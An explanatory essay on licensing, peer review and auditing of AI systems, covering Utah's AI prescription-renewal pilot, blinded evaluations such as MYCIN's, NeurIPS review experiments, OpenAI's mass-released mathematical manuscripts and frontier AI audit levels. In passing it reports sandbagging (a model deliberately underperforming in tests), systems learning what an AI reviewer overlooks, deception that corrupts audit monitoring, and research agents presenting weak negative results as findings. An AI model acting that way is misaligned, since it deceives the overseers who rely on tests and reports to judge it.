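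About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. In cases of disagreement, Doctronic rated the risk from none to minor-to-moderate. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The medical board's objection

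The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and, on 20 April, asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician still approved every renewal. It also pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and invited the board to examine the results. The reply addressed the immediate safety concern but not the board's concern about later phases, when prescriptions would go out before any physician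 had seen them.

The board influenced the terms. The memorandum of 6 May cited concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It proposed removing flecainide and asking patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. If a patient reported any, a physician would have to take over.

The memorandum also found a problem with liability. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. Discipline was also uncertain, because the licensing division had agreed not to take action against a clinician merely because their name appeared on a renewal that the AI had authorised.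 A patient could therefore receive a prescription with a doctor's name on it when no doctor was answerable to the licensing division for it and the company denied malpractice liability.

By late 2026, the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Hungarian news site Origo reported in October that physicians were still approving every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026), so Doctronic was still in the first phase after more than nine months of operation.

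Utah has meanwhile approved three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes them as covering refills, pelvic floor physiotherapy and acne. Nolla Health's acne system can write a patient's first prescription, but only for eight creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. A sample of that size can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, which may be enough when the most likely harm is dry skin. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the medical board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state also plans to use third-party evaluators.

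Bressman does not regard the Doctronic pilot as proper licensing. He compares it to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how unevenly medical schools trained their students. In his view, companies now choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after release. The pilot has a defined scope and a supervised stage, and the state can end the agreement at any time, but it lacks an independent entry test and a pass mark announced in advance.

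### Objections to licensing AI

Licensing can protect incumbents. Doctors on a licensing board might lose income to AI, and might demand evidence that nobody asks of doctors. The Cicero draft requires a two-thirds vote for new restrictions largely for this reason. But companies that want to enter the market have a commercial interest too. In Utah, professionals raised objections about specific drugs and risks, and the state acted on several of them after consulting other experts, so the professionals were not just protecting their own interests. A fair test for any new requirement is whether it would also apply to a human doing the same task with the same information. The Utah office used roughly this test when it decided not to make full medical records compulsory.

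Unlike a human specialist, a general model also has no natural scope. A language model with permission to renew prescriptions can still discuss chest pain, and patients will ask about it. Konrad and colleagues would license a deployment rather than the model. Simple guards like those Bloomfield and Rushby recommend can then enforce much of the scope, for instance by blocking prescriptions for unlisted drugs. Limiting what the model tells people is harder. Doctronic's agreement covers only renewals, but the company offers general health conversations on the same website outside the pilot's terms, so a patient may not notice where the supervised service ends.

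The updated model may also differ from the licensed one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. This could improve access, but the tuned version could also approve cases that the older one would rightly have passed to a physician. The 250 reviewed patients would provide little evidence about the tuned version, and the agreement defines its phases by number of patients, regardless of model version. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make major changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

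Defenders of licensing can reply that doctors change after qualifying too, and that software is easier to re-examine. A licence could name the version it covers and require the developer to repeat the entry tests after any significant change. Repeating the tests might take hours, but repeating the supervised stage takes much longer because it needs new patients and physicians' time. A regulator could require the supervised stage again only for changes that affect which cases the system approves, such as the one Oskowitz described. But someone would have to decide which changes are significant, which is hard when retraining can affect unrelated answers.

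## Peer review of systems and of their answers

People who judge whether an update to a system is significant need to know both the software and the work it does. Peer review is the usual way to get their judgement, but the term covers two activities. Referees may assess a paper in which developers explain how they built a system and how well it performed. Experts may also assess the system's answers, as the tax advisers did when they read a few hundred drafts before release. Developers can write a sound paper about a system that still gives bad advice in some cases, or misunderstand why their system gives good answers.

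### *Nature*'s review of DeepSeek-R1

Companies usually announce language models in reports that no outside referee has approved. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and *Nature* published a paper about it on 17 September. R1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

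In response to the referees, DeepSeek's team described the model in less human terms and added details about its safety and the kinds of data it was trained on, according to Poliverso's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent", because outsiders can hardly judge a system's risks unless its developers share how they made it. Another, Subbarao Kambhampati, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others can verify and improve its methods. He thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

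The review did not settle whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it did not publish the training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Readers therefore cannot check the statement directly. Other laboratories could provide indirect evidence by testing whether the published method produces similar reasoning without OpenAI's outputs. If it does, DeepSeek would not have needed them.

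In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (Springer Nature Communities), an AI governance researcher who criticised the R1 paper calls for independent audits and for journals to require structured documentation of training data. An auditor with access to non-public information could settle questions on which a referee has to take the developer's word. The review's timing also limited its value to users, who had been relying on R1 for eight months before the paper appeared.

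### Grading answers without knowing who wrote them

The standard design for judging answers is older than language models. Stanford's researchers had already asked specialists to grade MYCIN's advice on bacteria in the blood, but the specialists knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, therefore ran a blinded evaluation on meningitis:

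1. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from hospital records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.
2. MYCIN and eight people from Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.
3. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions wrote their own recommendations and then graded the ten prescriptions, which they saw in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

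The specialists classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The first two grades counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most graders | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
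| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The human scores show that MYCIN's 65%, which would look poor on its own, reflects disagreement among experts more than mistakes by the program. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many graders preferred a combination of drugs.

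The last column instead shows whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. By that standard, the doctors who treated the patients did as well as MYCIN. However, they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that looked only at whether the treatment worked would have rewarded overprescribing, but the expert graders could take it into account.

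MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty specialist, 52 to 50. Ten cases without a missed organism are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. People had prepared the summaries, so nobody tested whether MYCIN would have obtained the same information from a busy doctor at the bedside. Yu and colleagues called for further trials in clinical settings.

A larger study in 2025 kept the blinding but made the AI gather the information itself. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, and 20 primary care doctors had held typed consultations with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Typing put the doctors at a disadvantage, since few of them normally see patients that way. Blinding is also harder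 with a chatbot than it was with MYCIN, because consistently long, fluent replies may reveal a chatbot, while a prescription in a standard format reveals little about its author.

### How often reviewers agree

MYCIN's graders disagreed about many prescriptions, and reviewers of scientific papers also disagree a great deal. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the second without telling reviewers that another committee had the same paper, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

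| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the conference programme depended on which reviewers a paper got. The figures for 2021 count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

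Much of the disagreement among reviewers was about taste. Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to separate what a paper's reviewers had in common from each reviewer's general strictness and individual opinion of the paper. After they removed strictness, individual opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. In a 2021 survey about papers with split decisions, senior reviewers described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers.

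Other disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee missed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other found. Four papers that one committee had accepted, including one it had singled out as especially good, were eventually rejected because of a fatal flaw. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

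Conferences choose papers partly for how interesting they are, which matters much less in a tax return. Reviewers may therefore disagree less about expert advice than about NeurIPS papers when there is a clear right answer. Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Review scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. This is fairly encouraging for licensing, where reviewers mainly need to keep out bad systems.

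### When reviewers share a mistake

Agreement between reviewers also does not guarantee that they chose well. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree with each other but choose badly, because both accept the papers with the longest lists of references.

Suppose a system has given 100 wrong answers, and each reviewer misses 30 of them. In one scenario, the reviewers miss errors independently of one another. In the other, they all learned the same outdated rule, so they all miss the same 20 errors, and each also misses 10 of the other 80.

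| | Independent misses | Shared outdated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that one reviewer misses | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that two reviewers both miss | 9 | about 21 |
| Errors that three reviewers all miss | about 3 | about 20 |
| Wrong answers on which two reviewers agree | 58 | about 83 |

The two reviewers who share the outdated rule agree more often than the other pair, but together they miss more than twice as many errors. Someone who chose between the pairs by agreement rate alone would pick the worse one. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps.

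A reviewer and a system can also make the same mistakes if they rely on the same information, as when the Utah physicians judged renewals from information the AI had gathered. A second reviewer is more useful if they are likely to make different mistakes, for instance because they trained elsewhere.

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting a known number of errors in a paper. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training them made little difference afterwards. In an earlier experiment at the same journal, reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses.

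If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, three independent reviewers will together find about 64% of all errors. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers, like separately written programs, tend to fail on the same hard cases.

A licensing body could use the same method on the advisers who sign the tax system's drafts. It might slip 20 drafts with known errors into their queue and find that they correct 12, or 60%. If they correct 9 of every 100 ordinary drafts, the true number of wrong drafts would be about 15. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the system's real mistakes.

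### Experts who already know the problem

Reviewing a system's work is harder when the work is new to the reviewer. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. To have AI-generated research judged in depth, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each paper's research question to an AI agent and had members of the original teams grade the result. These graders had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not find their answer online.

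One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

Both agents completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and proposed hypotheses similar to the humans' own first ideas. But they abandoned promising approaches after small tests and presented the weak negative results as findings. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

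The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but two research questions are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The specific criticisms are easier to trust than the scores, because whether a conclusion follows from a handful of tests does not depend on who the grader is.

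Blind review avoids this bias, but it is easier to exploit. Producing a paper with AI takes little effort, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected still had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, so an acceptance, like a pass in an examination, means less after many attempts.

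### AI systems as reviewers

Careful reviewers are scarce, so developers increasingly use AI to review the work of AI. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, each agent could use three external reviewing tools and could also send its draft to a second AI that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the second AI never recommended acceptance, which matched the human experts' verdict. It also raised many of the same objections, such as hand-picked test cases and overstated conclusions.

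The AI reviewer was worse at showing which problems mattered most. It listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly adding caveats when they should have changed the research. The external tools also disagreed. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the other two criticised heavily, and both agents gave the favourable review too much weight.

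Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results cannot show whether the AI reviewer was accurate. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would also include good papers and measure how many the reviewer rejected.

OpenAI's GDPval study offers a larger comparison. It includes an automated grader that chooses between a model's work and a professional's. The grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. An AI grader may therefore come close to a second human opinion on average. But it may share the mistakes of the system it grades, and an average rate of agreement would not reveal this. Training a system to satisfy an AI reviewer adds another risk, since the system may learn what the reviewer overlooks.

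### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had largely produced. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release them. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about as much computing on average as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

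Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (3 of 722) is a minimum because nobody has yet read most of the manuscripts closely.

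The main difficulty is the time it takes to read the results. About 42% of the main results came with a computer-checkable proof, leaving roughly 216 without one. If each of these takes a specialist two weeks to verify, one person would need more than eight years. Many people can share the work, but each result needs someone from the right field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one of these had a machine-checked proof.

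Some of the papers are also very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could not understand the solution to one of his favourite problems, and would have binned the paper as a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the answer described it as "a serious hallucination". That answer may also be wrong, so it does not settle whether the result is correct.

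According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the American mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results OpenAI published to be correct or repairable, but that some proofs without a machine check would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would help others judge what the model can do, much as a count of rejected papers would in blind review.

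### What a proof checker establishes

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Mathematical proofs should also be easy to check in principle, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In practice, a long proof leaves out many steps that an expert has to fill in. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness in research-level problems is hard to establish without expert review.

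Lean is a programming language for writing proofs without gaps. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and what came before. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote the proof, and it checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first.

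noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains what this leaves to people. They have to look for added axioms, which could assume the very thing the author was supposed to prove, and for shortcuts that let a step through without proof. They also have to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. Suppose someone proves that every taxpayer who is both under 18 and over 65 owes nothing. The proof is valid because there are no such taxpayers, and it tells a real taxpayer nothing. A mistake of this kind is easy to make in a definition that runs to hundreds of lines. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

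The written paper may also differ from the proof the kernel checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the check supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to follow.

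Machine checking can let reviewers accept a proof they do not fully understand. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used throughout particle physics is mathematically sound. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. A committee of five outside physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November, while Lean's kernel checked the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicists as saying of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Other mathematicians can repeat the check because the committee published the code, although OpenAI had not yet released the written proof.

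Few expert answers can be checked completely. A program could verify that a tax bill follows from a formal version of the tax code and the figures a client entered. Tax lawyers would still have to confirm that the formal version matched the law, and no proof could show that the client had remembered all her income. Doctors could similarly formalise dose limits and known drug interactions for prescriptions, but they would still have to judge whether a patient's tiredness is a side effect or a new illness.

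## What an audit examines and how far its finding reaches

Reviewers judge the answers they are given, while auditors can also look for what nobody showed them, such as the clients with foreign income whom the tax company should not have been serving. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Most audits involve both verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures something, such as the share of drafts that contain an error.

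### From the claim to the re-test

An audit of the piano teacher's tax system could go like this:

1. The company makes a claim: it serves only clients with domestic income, and an adviser signs every draft. Auditors could not test a vaguer claim, such as that the company uses AI responsibly.
2. The auditors settle the criteria before they open any files. The licence supplies them here: no clients with foreign income and no unsigned drafts.
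3. They draw a boundary around the product, the versions, the offices and the period, for example all advice given between January and September.
4. They gather evidence. They compare the client list with the company's invoices to see that nobody is missing, then draw 400 files at random. If the company picked the files, it could leave out the embarrassing ones.
5. They test each file. A tax adviser works out the answer before reading the system's draft, so that a persuasive draft cannot influence the result.
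6. They report a finding. Twelve of the 400 files, or 3%, concern foreign income. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 1.6% and 5.2%. If the company had 20,000 clients in the period, about 300 to 1,000 of them were outside the licence.
7. The company finds a remedy. It blocks new clients who report foreign income, and it searches all its files for existing ones, because the sample contained only a few of them.
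8. The auditors re-test with files opened after the correction. By the 3/n rule, a clean sample of 100 would still be compatible with the 3% they found the first time, so they draw 300.

An audit can be accurate about everything it examines and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer's best-known product may have good controls while an internal version with wider permissions has few. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm when other software chains many of its actions together. If a company protects its public service but not the files that contain the model, a thief could run a copy without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of leading AI developers to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

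### Procedures, products and benchmark scores

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management system through which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors who certify a company against it might check that someone is responsible for each system and that staff record incidents and act on them. The company could pass even if one of its products gives poor advice, because detecting that requires assessing the product itself. A benchmark run is narrower still, since it scores a model on a fixed set of questions, usually without the rest of the product, and does not cover the company's records.

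The British Standards Institution (BSI) already certified organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 when it announced three more schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation governs its AI | Whether a particular product works |
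| New: risk management assessment | How a company identifies and controls the risks of one product | How often the product's answers are right |
| New: performance assessment for language models | Whether an application's answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic content | How the company handles complaints and updates |
| New: assessment of high-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data | Legal approval, which BSI cannot yet grant |

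The performance assessment is the closest to a benchmark, but it tests the finished application, including the effects of the customer's data, prompts and filters. A score for the underlying model would not reflect these effects.

BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The survey measures only attitudes, like the poll about doctors that O'Neill cites. BSI's own research found that only 28% of business leaders knew which data sources their AI models used for training or in operation. The others would struggle to produce the records that an audit needs.

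### What different kinds of access reveal

The most basic form of access, called black-box access, lets auditors send a system queries and read its answers. They can then measure an error rate or repeat a case with one detail changed. This access does not show what the developer knew about a fault, or whether the tested version is the one customers use.

Internal records can answer some of those questions. Incident reports may reveal a problem that the company never disclosed, and test logs may show that it ran 20 evaluations and published the best. Auditors can also interview staff to find out whether people follow the written procedures. But the company wrote the records, so auditors have to compare them with evidence it did not prepare.

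With white-box access, auditors can inspect a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and its internal activity while it works. They may also be able to train it further or remove its safeguards. This access helps them estimate how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in tests. Gray-box access gives auditors only some of the internals.

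Auditors who have the model's weights still need the company's records. No amount of work on the model would have revealed that the tax company was serving clients with foreign income. If the company built its product on another firm's model, it could not give its auditors the weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

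Developers have good reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or personal data. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Some secure test environments also hide the auditors' tests from the developer, so that it cannot train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

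### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to rely on a finding. They designed the levels for developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the most advanced.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
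|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records and interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
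| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

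The levels differ mainly in what the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-4, auditors no longer make that assumption. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms-control treaty verification.

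A high level does not mean that a company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could give auditors strong grounds to conclude that its safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count among the first examples a review that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a review an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

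The costs are loose estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and may gain from a larger market for audits. The classification is useful even to readers who doubt the timetable, because it requires auditors to state what they did not check.

### When European law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but in many cases the provider carries it out. The outside assessor, where there is one, is normally a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. In the Act's original 2024 text, the rules were:

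| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| High-risk biometric systems, if it has not | A notified body |
| Systems for employment, education, credit scoring and other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | Whoever the existing rules for that product require |

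Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the choice between self-assessment and a notified body for biometric systems, and SpringLex reproduces the self-assessment rule for the other listed uses. According to activeMind.legal, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's technical documents and quality management system, then monitors the quality management system, so it assesses procedures as well as the product.

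These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It also amended the article on who assesses what. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that its text does not yet include the changes, so the 2024 rules may be partly out of date.

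BSI is seeking designation as a notified body. Until it succeeds, its biometric assessment can only help a provider prepare for the official one.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their website and notify candidates. European providers assess their hiring software themselves.

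The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

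*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to correct mistakes. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

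This does not prove that the others broke the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30%, but not if it gives all three equal weight, even though the software is the same. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and there is no formal way under the law to challenge their decision. When researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

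A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is waiting for an auditor, or is withholding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell which of the others are failing to.

The published results were nearly all favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a motive to withhold an audit, because a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost more than the penalty for breaking the law, which is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year.

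Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it looks, because the earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits. If every ratio has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, as in the earlier study, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about an even chance of including at least one below 0.8.

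Gerchick and colleagues also found weaknesses in the evidence behind the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. They calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants of unknown background might all belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

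If the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most successful group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.9. Suppose the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If they all belonged to this group, its rate could be anywhere from 30% (if none were selected) to 63% (if all were), and its ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could examine might have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

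Some audits contained hardly any information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of these audits used a random number generator for the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to show equal treatment no matter how biased the tool is. The law also lets employers pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants.

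The required measurement can also miss bias in the decision itself. For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

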